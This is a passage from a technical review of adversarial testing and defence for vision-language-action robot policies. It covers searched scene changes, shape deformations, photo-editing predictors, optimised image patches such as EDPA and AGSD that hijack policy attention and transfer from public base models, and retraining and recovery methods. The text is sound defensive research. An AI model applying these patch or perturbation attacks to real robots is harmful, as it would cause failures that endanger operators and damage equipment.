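| Change | OpenVLA, random | OpenVLA, searched | OpenVLA-OFT, random | OpenVLA-OFT, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright rotation | 55.7% | 82.6% | 42.0% | 67.6% |
| Light position | 38.1% | 62.6% | 25.6% | 48.2% |
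| Image position | 33.2% | 71.2% | 21.2% | 56.6% |

The search raised the failure rate by about 26 percentage points over random rotation even though no object could fall over, so awkward poses cannot explain the whole effect. The lighting results are harder to apply to a real workplace because the light, with a radius of 50 pixels, seems more like a bright spot in the image than a lamp that casts shadows.

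OpenVLA failed most often on long tasks. Rotations found by search made it fail in 97.8% of rollouts on LIBERO-Long, compared with 71.2% on LIBERO-Spatial. An early error has more time to grow in a longer task, but OpenVLA already failed in 46.3% of LIBERO-Long rollouts without any disturbance.

The earlier version also reports tests of the three kinds of change on a real arm, with 50 trials of each and an average attack success rate of 44.6%. That figure alone does not show how many of the failures were caused by the changes, since some might have happened anyway.

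### Retraining on the scenes that the search found

Liu, Ruan and colleagues then trained π0.5 on harmful scenes from their searches. Its failure rates fell for all three kinds of change.

| Condition | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Searched rotation | 85.8% | 56.8% |
| Searched image position | 45.5% | 24.3% |
| Searched light position | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| Undisturbed scene | 4.0% | 5.0% |

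Clean performance fell only slightly after retraining. If each clean average covers 2,000 rollouts, as in the usual LIBERO test, a one-point rise in the failure rate could be due to chance. The improvement under rotation shows that many of the failures were avoidable, since training cannot solve an impossible task. But the retrained policy still failed in more than half of the rotations found by search, well above the original policy's 35% failure rate under random rotations. Some of those scenes may be impossible, and others may need more training data.

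The account of this result describes collecting harmful scenes and training on them, but it doesn't mention a new search against the retrained policy. If the test reused scenes from the original search, the figures measure resistance to a fixed attack, and an adaptive attack could find a higher failure rate. The old scenes would be a particularly weak test here because the dangerous regions were so narrow. If retraining moved one by a few degrees, the old scenes would miss it.

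A second comparison would show whether the search was worth the effort. A team could train another copy of π0.5 on the same number of randomly rotated scenes, then search for failures in both copies. Without that control, the team couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from training on more rotated objects, however they were chosen.

### How many rollouts a search needs

An *Eva-VLA* search tries up to 500 candidates over 50 rounds. Searching separately for each of three kinds of change in each of ten tasks would take up to 10 × 3 × 500 = 15,000 rollouts, at one rollout per candidate. If each rollout takes 30 seconds and they run one after another, that is up to 125 hours, or 500 hours for all four LIBERO suites.

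In the earlier version of *Eva-VLA*, failure rates rose steeply during the first 20 rounds and levelled off between rounds 40 and 50. Stopping after 20 rounds would cut the 125 hours to 50 and still capture much of the rise in failure rates, which may be enough for a first look at a new policy.

But one rollout per candidate is often too few. Suppose every permitted scene has the same true failure rate of 10%. About 50 of 500 single rollouts will fail, and the search will move towards those scenes although they are no worse than the others. Running each candidate from 20 starting states would give a much better estimate, but it would raise the total to 300,000 rollouts, which would take 2,500 hours in series or about 39 hours with 64 simulations running in parallel at full speed.

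Hansen notes that moving the centre only part of the way towards the selected candidates also helps with noisy scores. This reduces the influence of a lucky or unlucky rollout. Whatever the settings, a team should rerun the final scenes from fresh starting states before reporting a failure rate. The search chose those scenes for their bad scores, so the original scores make them look more harmful than they are.

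Another way to reduce the number of rollouts is to predict which scenes are worth running. *FATE-VLA* (2026) trains a surrogate, a model that needs less compute than a rollout and estimates from earlier results whether a scene will cause failure. The method also favours scenes that differ from those already tried. On four VLAs, it found more failures, and more varied ones, than random testing or a search for variety alone. Variety matters for retraining because a policy learns little about other problems from 500 versions of the same awkward grasp. CMA-ES tends to produce such repetition because it concentrates on one region at a time. Restarting it from several distant centres is a simple alternative, and language-model agents that invent scenes, as in *SimEX* (2026), can go beyond a fixed list of settings.

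### Small changes of shape

The searches above leave the objects themselves unchanged, but real parts vary in shape. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched for small changes in shape that make a robot fail to grasp an object, insert a USB plug or open a drawer.

Goel and colleagues change the shape of a 3D model by choosing a few handle points to move and a few anchor points to keep in place. A program then bends the rest of the surface smoothly between them, which avoids the torn or spiky objects that would result from moving every point independently. A person can choose the handles, or a vision-language model can do it from four views of the object with numbered points. The vision-language model first proposes groups of points that would change the shape in a meaningful way, then ranks the groups by whether similar objects exist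 in the real world and how likely the change is to make the robot fail.

The search is simpler than CMA-ES. In each of ten rounds, it tests ten shapes, keeps those with the lowest success rates and copies them to fill the next round. It then changes a random half of each copy's handle positions, so that one useful change can remain while the search adjusts another. Each shape gets 64 grasping trials or 128 insertion trials from varied starting positions. A full search uses 6,400 grasps or 12,800 insertions, which run in parallel and take half an hour to four hours on one graphics card.

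Goel and colleagues tested a widely used grasp-prediction network on 22 household objects. After each lift, the robot shook the object 10 cm sideways, and any slip counted as a failure. The table gives the average relative drop in success for the worst shape found. A fall from 80% to 20%, for example, is a relative drop of 75%.

| Who chose the handles | Random deformation | Search |
|---|---|---|
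| A fixed geometric rule | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| A vision-language model | 65.1% | 76.3% |

Random deformation alone caused most of the drop in success, so the search added much less here than it did for rotations in *Eva-VLA*. Choosing the worst result also inflates every figure in the table. If 100 identical objects each had a true success rate of 50%, the worst of them would on average score only about 34% in 64 trials. This effect applies to both random deformation and the search, so the gap between them is more informative than either number.

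The best way to choose handles depended on the task. For grasping, handles chosen by the vision-language model caused a larger average drop than those chosen by a person (76% compared with 63%). Handles chosen by people caused larger drops for the drawer (99% compared with 62%) and for a plug-inserting policy that receives only positions (74% compared with 67%). The model had trouble proposing sensible handles for parts such as USB connectors, possibly because such parts were rare in its training data. An engineer who knows where the contact forces act should probably choose the handles for an industrial part.

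Shape changes also need a limit. Goel and colleagues cap the average distance that the handles move and scale back any candidate that exceeds it:

$$d_i'=s\,d_i,\qquad s=\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\tau}{\tfrac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert d_j\rVert}\Big\}$$

Here dᵢ is the movement of handle i, M is the number of handles and τ is the limit. If three handles move by 1, 2 and 3 mm, the average is 2 mm, so a limit of 1 mm halves every movement. With a limit in place, the average relative drop for grasping was still 58.3%.

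Limiting the average handle movement is too loose a constraint for a part with known manufacturing tolerances. With three handles and an average limit of 1 mm, one handle could move 3 mm if the other two stayed still. The bin-picking threat model allows only measured manufacturing variation, so a search using that model should limit each handle separately and also measure the finished surface.

### Printed shapes and fine-tuning

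Goel and colleagues tested some of the harmful shapes on real robots, which is rare for searches run in simulation. They printed two altered USB plugs in plastic and ran 40 insertion trials with each. They also printed an altered mustard bottle and an altered screwdriver and ran 20 grasping trials with each.

| Object | Normal shape, real robot | Altered shape, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| First altered plug | 90% | 22.5% |
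| Second altered plug | 90% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% |

In simulation, the same policy had inserted the altered plugs in 25% and 45% of trials, close to the real rates. The first plug's real rate of 22.5%, measured over 40 trials, has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 38%, and the simulated 25% is well within it. This is direct evidence that a search can find real weaknesses, not just faults in the simulator, even for a task with millimetre tolerances. But the evidence covers only four shapes, and rigid plastic parts are easier to simulate than soft or slippery ones.

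Fine-tuning then recovered most of the lost performance. Two copies of the insertion policy were fine-tuned, each on the normal plug and one of the altered plugs. In simulation, success rose from 25% to 87.8% on the first altered plug and from 45% to 93.8% on the second. On the real robot, without further training, the new policies succeeded in 90% and 82.5% of trials, respectively. These results also prove that both altered plugs fit the socket, which the search alone could not establish.

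Training on the first altered plug seems to have reduced performance on the normal plug, although the paper describes that performance as preserved. Simulated success with the normal plug fell from 96% to 87.5%, and with 128 trials for each figure, chance is an unlikely explanation for a drop that large. The real robot's success fell from 90% to 85%, but 40 trials are too few to distinguish that from no change. The copy trained on the second altered plug still succeeded with the normal plug in 96% of simulated trials.

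A more demanding test used a policy that builds a 3D picture of the plug from depth cameras. It trained on five altered plugs and the normal one together. Success on the altered plugs rose from 31.3% to 81.3%, while success on the normal plug went from 86% to 87.3%. But all of these policies faced the same shapes in training and testing. The gains show that a policy can learn particular difficult shapes, and testing whether it can also handle new ones would require another search for difficult shapes.

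The method also needs a clean 3D model without holes. A mesh from a scanned scene often has gaps and stray surfaces, so a team would have to repair it before deforming it. For the red plug, the manufacturer's design file would be a better starting point than the scan.

### Editing photographs to predict failures

Building a simulator that looks right can take months, and some teams want to know sooner how a change of lighting or table colour will affect a policy. RoboART, the system presented in *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), edits photographs from the robot's cameras instead of simulating the scene, and predicts the policy's success rate without running a rollout in the changed scene.

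It works as follows.

1. An image generator edits photographs from the start of ordinary rollouts, following a written instruction such as "change the colour of the mat to blue".
2. It makes four versions of each photograph. A vision-language model keeps the best one or rejects them all.
3. The policy converts each edited image into its internal features, and the program measures how far these lie from the features of ordinary training images.
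4. The program flags an image as abnormal if this distance exceeds a threshold τ.

The predicted success rate under a change f is the share of images that it does not flag:

$$\hat R_f=1-\frac{\text{number of edited images with distance above }\tau}{\text{number of edited images}}$$

The program sets the threshold τ from the policy's known success rate in ordinary conditions. If the robot normally succeeds in 65% of rollouts, τ is set so that the program flags 35% of unedited images. If the program then flags 80 of 100 images with blue light, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%. The calculation assumes that unfamiliar images and failed rollouts increase together. That is plausible, but a policy can succeed despite a strange object in the background or fail in a scene that looks normal.

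Majumdar and colleagues checked RoboART's predictions in more than 500 trials on a real arm. They used two grasping policies with different designs, which each succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. The twelve changes were three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height. Changing the table height cut one policy's success rate to about 10%, while adding a person made little difference. RoboART correctly ranked the height change as more harmful.

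The average gap between predicted and real success rates was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With 20 trials per condition, noise alone would produce an average gap of at most about nine points, so the predictions for the second policy contain substantial errors of their own, although the paper puts the larger gap roughly within the noise. The rank correlations, which measure whether the changes come out in the right order, were 0.8 and 0.7. They depended on settings such as the number of training images in the comparison, which differed between the two policies. With less favourable settings, the correlations fell as low as 0.49 and 0.17. A team without real trials could not be sure of choosing the good settings.

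The predictions were still useful for deciding what data to collect. Majumdar and colleagues recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions: blue light, a changed table height and a blue table. They then trained the first policy further on a mixture of 80% old and 20% new data. Its success rate was then two to seven times as high in those three conditions, and two to five times as high with other light and table colours. Performance in ordinary conditions also improved.

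The experiment compared the retrained policy with the policy before this extra training. A policy trained on 300 new demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions might also have improved, so the experiment does not show how much the predictions contributed. However, the gains under untested colours suggest that the policy learned to rely less on colour in general.

Edited images, like simulated ones, differ from real ones. Editing the lighting did not change objects' shadows, and the program edited the overhead and wrist images separately, so a new object could have a different shape in each view. To imitate a change in table height, the program only enlarged the part of the image that contained the table. RoboART also uses only the first moment of a rollout, before the robot can make or correct an error.

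Some changes don't show in a photograph, such as a heavier plug that looks the same as a light one, or a delayed command, which is invisible until the arm moves. For the bin-picking arm, edited photographs could show within a day whether a new mat or a coloured lamp is worth investigating, but testing mass, friction, bumps and delays requires rollouts in the twin.

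## Fine-tuning the robot's policy on attacked images

For *Eva-VLA*, Liu and colleagues first collected harmful scenes and then trained the policy on them. When the attack is a printed patch, a team can instead alternate thousands of times between improving the patch and correcting the policy. This alternation closely follows the min-max formula, and training needs only recorded camera images, not rollouts.

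### The basic procedure

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) and a training method based on it. Both work on the policy's visual encoder, the network that divides a camera image into small tiles and converts each into a list of numbers called features. The rest of the policy uses these features and the instruction to produce an action.

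Training starts with a copy of the original encoder and a patch of random colours. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded images and their instructions.
2. At fixed intervals, replace the patch with new random colours.
3. Paste the patch into the images and adjust its colours for K steps to increase the attack loss.
4. Update the encoder so that both the attacked and the clean images give features close to the original encoder's features for the clean images.

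The attack loss is α₁L_patch + (1 − α₁)L_align, where

$$L_{\text{patch}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(p_i,p_i')/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(p_i,p_j')/\tau)},\qquad L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p_i',w_j)\big|$$

Here pᵢ is the feature list of tile i in the clean image, pᵢ′ is its feature list in the attacked image, and wⱼ represents word j of the instruction. There are N tiles and M words. The cosine measures how similar two lists are, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. L_patch grows when a tile's clean features are less similar to its own attacked features than to those of other tiles. L_align grows when the patch changes how well the tiles match the words, for example when the tile that shows the plug no longer matches "plug". Xu and colleagues set α₁ to 0.8, which gives most of the weight to L_patch.

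The encoder's loss is

$$\min_{E}\;\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\alpha_2\,\big\|E(v)-E_0(v)\big\|^2+(1-\alpha_2)\,\big\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where v is a clean image, v⊕δ is the same image with the patch pasted in, E is the encoder in training and E₀ is the frozen original. The first term preserves the encoder's response to clean images. The second trains it to give the features it would have given without the patch. Since both terms aim at the original features, the new encoder fits straight back into the policy.

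Xu and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of pasting patches into recorded images. The recordings don't give the positions of objects, so the patch sometimes covers something important. If it hides the plug, the second term pushes the encoder towards the features of a plug that the camera cannot see. The recordings also don't show where one physical patch would appear in two camera views, so Xu and colleagues attacked each camera with its own patch. A digital twin can solve both problems, because it contains the positions of all the objects and can render a patch on the bin wall from both cameras.

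### Results on OpenVLA

Xu and colleagues trained OpenVLA's encoder for 50,000 rounds on batches of 16 images. The patch covered about 5% of the image. The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites. UADA and UPA are earlier patch attacks designed to push OpenVLA's actions away from the correct ones.

| Patch in the image | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
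| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |

Training removed almost all the harm from random noise, but the policy still failed in about two-thirds of rollouts under EDPA, the attack it had trained on. The remaining harm was greater in long tasks. Compared with clean images, EDPA raised the trained policy's failure rate by 22 percentage points on LIBERO-Spatial and 42 points on LIBERO-Long.

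An attacker doesn't need a copy of the final policy to use EDPA. Xu and colleagues optimised the patch on OpenVLA's base model, and the LIBERO versions made from that model failed in 75% of rollouts. This kind of transfer was much weaker for OpenVLA-OFT, which failed in 30% of rollouts, and π0, which failed in 24% (15% without a patch). A team that fine-tunes a public model should therefore assume that outsiders can compute patches that work against the fine-tuned version, even if its parameters are private.

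### Choosing the parameters and the data

Training only the encoder is the least disruptive choice because it requires no action labels and leaves the rest of the policy unchanged. But it can only correct errors that come from the images. The bin-picking threat model also includes late commands, and changing the encoder can't make the arm compensate for a delay.

Adapters reach more of the policy. The common form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction:

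$$W'=W+BA$$

where B has only a few columns and A has only as many rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a correction of rank 32 has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training the whole policy allows the largest changes, but it also gives the most freedom to overwrite what the policy learned from its original data. The studies described here used different attacks as well as different trained parameters, so they don't show which choice is best.

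The share of clean data controls a similar balance. In the encoder's loss, α₂ = 0.5 gives clean and attacked images equal weight. Raising α₂ towards 1 preserves clean performance but removes the reason to change the encoder. When the training loss compares actions with demonstrations, clean data is also needed to keep the policy precise at its task.

More inner steps make the patch stronger in each round but require more computation. A round needs two gradient calculations with K = 1, one for the patch and one for the encoder, and eleven with K = 10, so training with K = 10 would take roughly five times as long. Xu and colleagues used K = 1, but the patch still receives about 1,000 updates before each reset because it carries over between rounds. Their attack runs allowed up to 50,000 updates, so the encoder may have trained mostly on patches weaker than those in the test. This could explain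 part of the remaining 66% failure rate. They did not compare other values of K or other reset intervals, so both are worth tuning.

A policy trained on one kind of perturbation may gain little against others. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (2025) tested VLAs under 17 perturbations of images, instructions, actions and surroundings. Models that earlier work had made robust to visual perturbations were no more robust to the other kinds. The training set should therefore contain every kind of perturbation in the threat model, at the full permitted strength.

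### Keeping attention off the patch

Many VLAs calculate an action from a weighted mixture of tile features. The weights, called attention, are always positive and add up to one:

$$P_k=\frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

where s_k is the score of tile k. A tile with a very high score therefore takes weight away from all the others. Suppose the plug has a score of 3, the gripper 2 and the bin wall 0, with τ = 1. The plug gets 71% of the attention. If a patch with a score of 5 appears, it takes 84%, and the plug's share falls to 11% although its own score is the same. The policy then chooses its action almost entirely from the features of the patch.

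Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, call this attention hijacking. They designed a patch attack, AGSD, that draws the attention of the policy's action outputs to the patch while also disrupting the image features and their match with the instruction. It made OpenVLA fail in every rollout on all four LIBERO suites. Their defence, SARF, trains the encoder on attacked images and uses the original policy's response to the clean images as a reference. The loss has three terms:

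- The feature term keeps each tile's features pointing in the same direction as in the reference.
- The attention term penalises any difference between the two policies' attention, counting only the attention that determines the action.
- The geometry term preserves the similarities between pairs of tiles, with most weight on pairs that matter for the instruction.

The geometry term weights each pair of tiles by (mᵢmⱼ)², where mᵢ is the attention from the instruction's words to tile i in the reference. If m is 0.8 for the plug, 0.5 for the gripper and 0.1 for bare table, the plug and gripper pair has a weight of 0.16, and the plug and table pair has a weight of 0.0064. Background changes therefore have little influence on training.

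After SARF training, OpenVLA's average failure rate was 23.5% without a patch, almost the same as the original 23.2%. It was 26% to 27% under UADA, UPA and EDPA, and 28.6% under an AGSD patch newly optimised against the trained policy. Apart from the AGSD results, the figures for Xu and colleagues' training exactly match those in their own paper. The two methods were therefore probably not tested on the same copies of the older patches, which makes the comparison between them less direct than it appears.

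Zhang and colleagues also removed the terms one at a time. These are failure rates on LIBERO-Spatial.

| Training loss | No patch | Random patch | AGSD patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.2% | 35.8% | 100% |
| All three terms | 14.4% | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| Without attention term | 14.2% | 44.6% | 87.5% |
| Without geometry term | 14.0% | 21.5% | 35.8% |
| Without feature term | 31.6% | 34.9% | 37.2% |

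The attention term provided most of the protection, while the feature term preserved performance on clean images. Matching features but not attention left the policy nearly as vulnerable as before, which supports the idea that the patch works by capturing the policy's attention.

Zhang and colleagues tested three tasks on a real PiPER arm, running 100 trials per task in each condition. The original policy succeeded in 72% of trials without a patch and 23% with a printed AGSD patch. Under the same patch, the policy from Xu and colleagues' method succeeded in 41% and the SARF policy in 65%. Zhang and colleagues report the arm's success rate without a patch only for the original policy, so their results don't show whether either method lowers it. SARF also needs access to the attention between actions and images. It would need an equivalent signal for policies such as π0, which generate actions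 differently.

### Separating robustness from the task

In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that clean and perturbed data train a policy in conflicting ways, since clean images reward sensitivity to fine detail and perturbed images reward ignoring it. They therefore train the policy in two stages with the same action-prediction loss. The first stage is 50,000 steps on perturbed demonstrations, beginning with altered instructions and moving on to altered images, with each kind becoming harder over time. The second is 8,000 steps on clean demonstrations at a tenth of the learning rate. For the OpenVLA models, both stages train LoRA adapters of rank 32.

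The method draws its perturbations at random from a fixed list, so it is a form of domain randomization with a schedule. Its results are therefore not evidence that the policy resists optimised patches.

The table gives OpenVLA's success rates under perturbations that were part of training and under new ones.

| Training | Instructions, seen | Instructions, new | Images, seen | Images, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
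| None | 47.1% | 44.9% | 47.0% | 68.6% |
| Clean and perturbed data mixed | 65.6% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 67.4% |
| Two stages, no rise in difficulty | 62.6% | 51.9% | 46.1% | 64.4% |
| First stage only | 60.3% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 64.8% |
| Full method | 68.1% | 55.8% | 51.3% | 68.6% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that separating the stages is better than mixing the data, but the table only partly supports this. For images, the full method did no better than mixed training on familiar perturbations and no better than the untrained policy on new ones. Training in two stages without rising difficulty did worse than mixed training in every column, so separation alone did not produce the gain. The final clean stage clearly helped, since the policy did worse everywhere without it.

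Their gradient measurements also suggest that perturbed images conflict less with clean training than perturbed instructions do. The cosine between the gradients for clean and perturbed data was 0.51 for images and 0.09 for instructions, where a negative value would mean the gradients opposed each other. A bin-picking team concerned only with visual changes could reasonably start with a mix of clean and perturbed data and finish with a short stage on clean data.

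Under heavy random noise, OpenVLA succeeded in 1.0% of rollouts after STRONG-VLA training and in 60.9% after training with RobustVLA, the method from *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger noise used in RobustVLA's training.

They also tested OpenVLA-OFT on a real arm, with ten trials per condition. Over two tasks and three kinds of image change, successes rose from 29 to 42 out of 60. With unaltered images, successes at placing a cube on a plate fell from eight to six, but ten trials are too few to show whether performance really declined.

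### Lost clean performance

The simplest sign that fine-tuning has damaged a policy is a lower success rate in undisturbed scenes, but an average can hide it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the failure rate in undisturbed scenes rose by only 1.5 points on average, but it rose from 12.0% to 17.3% on LIBERO-Object and fell from 26.9% to 22.8% on LIBERO-Goal. The fall on LIBERO-Goal may come from an unusually poor baseline, because Zhang and colleagues measured a failure rate of only 20.8% for the original OpenVLA on the same tasks.

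A policy can also lose an ability that the benchmark never tests. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, on images with random changes of brightness, sharpness and colour, including every possible shift of hue. An optimised spotlight had reduced the original policy's success on LIBERO-Object from 89% to zero. The retrained policy succeeded in 93% of rollouts under the spotlight and 90% under normal light, so on this benchmark the defence appears complete and without any loss of ability.

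Watanabe and colleagues then removed all colour from the camera images. The original policy's success rate fell to 10%, but the retrained policy's stayed at 90% because it had learned to ignore colour. The ordinary scores had not revealed this because LIBERO seldom requires a robot to tell identical shapes apart by colour. When a real arm had to pick either the red or the blue of two otherwise identical balls, the retrained policy succeeded in 49% of trials under normal light, compared with 79% for the original. Nine in ten of the retrained policy's failures involved the wrong ball.

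The remedy kept hue fixed and varied everything else. The resulting policy succeeded in 95% of trials under normal light and 89% under the spotlight. After the same change, π0.5 succeeded in only 51% of trials under normal light, but it had confused the colours even before retraining.

SmolVLA learned to ignore colour even though its visual encoder was frozen throughout, so the change must have happened in the later parts of the policy. If an arm has to find a red plug among plugs of other colours, the clean test needs scenes in which only colour identifies the right plug. Repeating the test in greyscale is a quick additional check. A policy that still succeeds must be using some unintended cue.

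### Reliance on one camera

A policy with two cameras can lower its training loss by relying on whichever camera the perturbations disturb less. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions "view collapse" in passing as a failure of adversarial training in robots with several cameras. The figures below measure how much policies without adversarial training rely on one camera, so they don't show how much retraining adds to that reliance.

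In *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026), a policy with both a scene camera and a wrist camera was tested on a benchmark that moved only the scene camera. Its success fell by 19 points, compared with 67 points for a similar policy that had only the scene camera. The first policy did well because it relied on the wrist camera, which the benchmark did not move. It still completed about two-thirds of tasks without the scene camera but almost none without the wrist camera.

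Models differ in which camera they rely on most. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) found that five of six models were more sensitive to disturbance of the wrist view, while the sixth relied more on the outside view. Varying colours and textures in training does not necessarily correct this reliance on one camera. In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026), the success rate of policies trained with varied appearance fell by 56 percentage points when the wrist camera was masked. The drop was about the same when training varied each camera's appearance independently.

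A team can detect view collapse by masking each camera in turn before and after retraining. Suppose masking the outside camera lowers the policy's score by 25 points before retraining but only 3 afterwards, while the drop from masking the wrist camera grows from 40 points to 80. The policy has stopped relying on the outside camera, even if its score under attack has improved.

One remedy is to randomly mask the camera the policy relies on more during training. *MaskVLA* (2026) masks the outside camera of OpenVLA-OFT so that the policy uses the wrist view more. A team whose policy already depends on the wrist camera would have to mask that one instead. Attacks should also cover each camera separately and both together. Training the encoder to reproduce clean features may carry less risk than training on actions, because its loss does not directly reward ignoring a camera. In *Robustness as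 a Transferable Skill*, OpenVLA-OFT policies trained with Xu and colleagues' method did almost equally well whichever camera the original patches attacked.

### Memorising a style of patch

Training can also teach a policy to recognise the patches it has seen instead of resisting patches in general. A sign of this is that the policy improves a lot against the attack used in training but much less against others. EDPA and UADA each made the original OpenVLA policy fail in almost every LIBERO-Spatial rollout. After Xu and colleagues' training, it failed in 39% of rollouts under EDPA and 65% under UADA. Under AGSD, its failure rate averaged 97% across all four LIBERO suites.

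Memorisation probably does not fully explain that last figure, because AGSD was also the stronger attack on an undefended OpenVLA-OFT, which failed in 98% of rollouts under AGSD and 65% under EDPA. Before concluding that a policy has memorised a style, a team should compare the attacks on a policy that neither of them defeats completely. OpenVLA is unsuitable because it failed every time under both attacks.

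The patches made with EDPA, UADA and UPA all contained shapes like a robot arm, which a policy could memorise. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoder is overly sensitive to the arm because it appears in almost every training image. An encoder that learns to suppress arm-like shapes inside flat squares may still be vulnerable to a patch with a different pattern, and in the worst case it could also suppress the real gripper.

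Resetting the patch adds some variety, but every new patch is still square and optimized for the same objective. It is more useful to vary the attack objective, the patch's size and shape, and the surface it appears on. A team should also reserve at least one kind of attack for testing. For the bin-picking arm, the team could train on EDPA patches rendered on the bin walls and test with an AGSD patch on the table.

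## Training the robot to recover after it is disturbed

Xu and colleagues paste patches into camera images from recorded demonstrations, which trains the policy to resist a patch while the task is going well. Those recordings rarely show what to do after something has gone wrong. If a bump moves the red plug just as the gripper closes, the gripper is left empty, the plug is against the bin wall, and the wrist camera shows a view unlike any in the training data. To learn to recover, the policy needs examples of such states and of actions that lead out of them.

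### Why more demonstrations are not enough

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed this problem for policies that imitate an expert. Suppose such a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. If each step of the task costs between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total cost J over T steps satisfies

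$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\varepsilon$$

where π* is the expert. T is squared because a mistake can happen at any step and can spoil every step after it. The bound can be much lower if ε is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+u\,T\varepsilon$$

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

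Suppose a bin-picking rollout has 200 steps and the policy's error rate ε is one in a thousand steps. If ε is measured on the expert's states, the bound is 40 extra bad steps. If ε is measured on the policy's own states and the expert can make up for any error within ten steps (u = 10), the bound is two. But if a mistake can throw the plug out of reach, u is close to 200 and the advantage disappears. Corrective training, like the threat model, therefore depends on the task still being possible.

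Ross and colleagues' method for training on the policy's own states is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat, then keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

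In a kart-racing game, a policy that imitated a human driver kept falling off the track however many expert laps it trained on. The laps were all similar and included no examples of getting back from the edge. With DAgger and one lap of new data per round, the policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy trained only on its runs got stuck whenever it ended up right against one. A robot trained in a digital twin can learn from the same kind of expert, because the simulator holds the exact position of every object.

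### Errors that remain after a patch is gone

A patch can push a robot into unfamiliar states within seconds. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the lasting damage by removing an EDPA patch partway through a rollout and letting the same policy continue with clean images. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs actions in chunks of eight steps, with five chunks lasting two seconds. They counted the patch's duration from when it began to change the actions clearly more than a random patch would.

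Three controls tested simpler explanations for any damage:

- A random patch of the same size, in the same place, hid the same part of the image.
- Random errors, as large as those the EDPA patch caused, disturbed the actions in a new direction at every chunk.
- Errors of the same size pushed in one random direction throughout.

The table gives the share of rollouts that still completed the task after the disturbance ended.

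| Disturbance | LIBERO-Long, 1 chunk | LIBERO-Long, 5 chunks | LIBERO-Goal, 1 chunk | LIBERO-Goal, 5 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random patch | 93.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% | 93.3% |
| Errors in changing directions | 97.3% | 89.9% | 94.6% | 93.3% |
| Errors in one direction | 96.0% | 87.0% | 96.7% | 85.4% |
| EDPA patch | 70.7% | 36.2% | 93.5% | 39.3% |

After five chunks on LIBERO-Long, the gap between the EDPA patch and errors in one direction was 51 percentage points (95% confidence interval 38 to 62). Hidden pixels, large errors and steady errors therefore do not explain the lasting damage by themselves. Wu and colleagues do not identify the cause. A plausible explanation is that the patch produces errors in directions that matter for the task, while a random push often moves the gripper somewhere harmless.

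No object left the workspace in any of these rollouts, and every failed rollout ran out of time. This suggests that a better policy could have recovered from many of these states. The original OpenVLA was even more fragile. After five chunks, it recovered in 3% of rollouts with the EDPA patch and 42% with a random patch.

The comparison requires returning the simulator to exactly the same moment, which a standard LIBERO snapshot does not do. The snapshot omits the gripper's internal command, the latest camera observation and some settings for fixtures and display. Restoring it could change pixel values by up to 198 out of 255 even though the saved physics state was identical. Wu and colleagues saved the missing variables and checked that each restored rollout repeated the original actions. A team that collects corrections from saved failures in a twin should run the same check.

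They then compared four ways of training the policy, using the same number of frames and training steps for each:

- Image augmentation changed the colours and quality of the expert's images.
- Offline adversarial fine-tuning pasted EDPA patches onto the expert's images.
- Single-duration recovery training used states that the robot reached after one short attack.
- The full recovery adapter used states from one, two and five chunks after the attack began.

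For both kinds of recovery training, the correct action in each state was the one that the original policy would take without the patch. In the test, the original policy controlled the robot for one or five chunks of the attack before the retrained policy took over. The patches were new and stayed in view to the end.

| Training | LIBERO-Long, takeover after 1 chunk | LIBERO-Long, after 5 | LIBERO-Goal, after 1 | LIBERO-Goal, after 5 |
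|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Image augmentation | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
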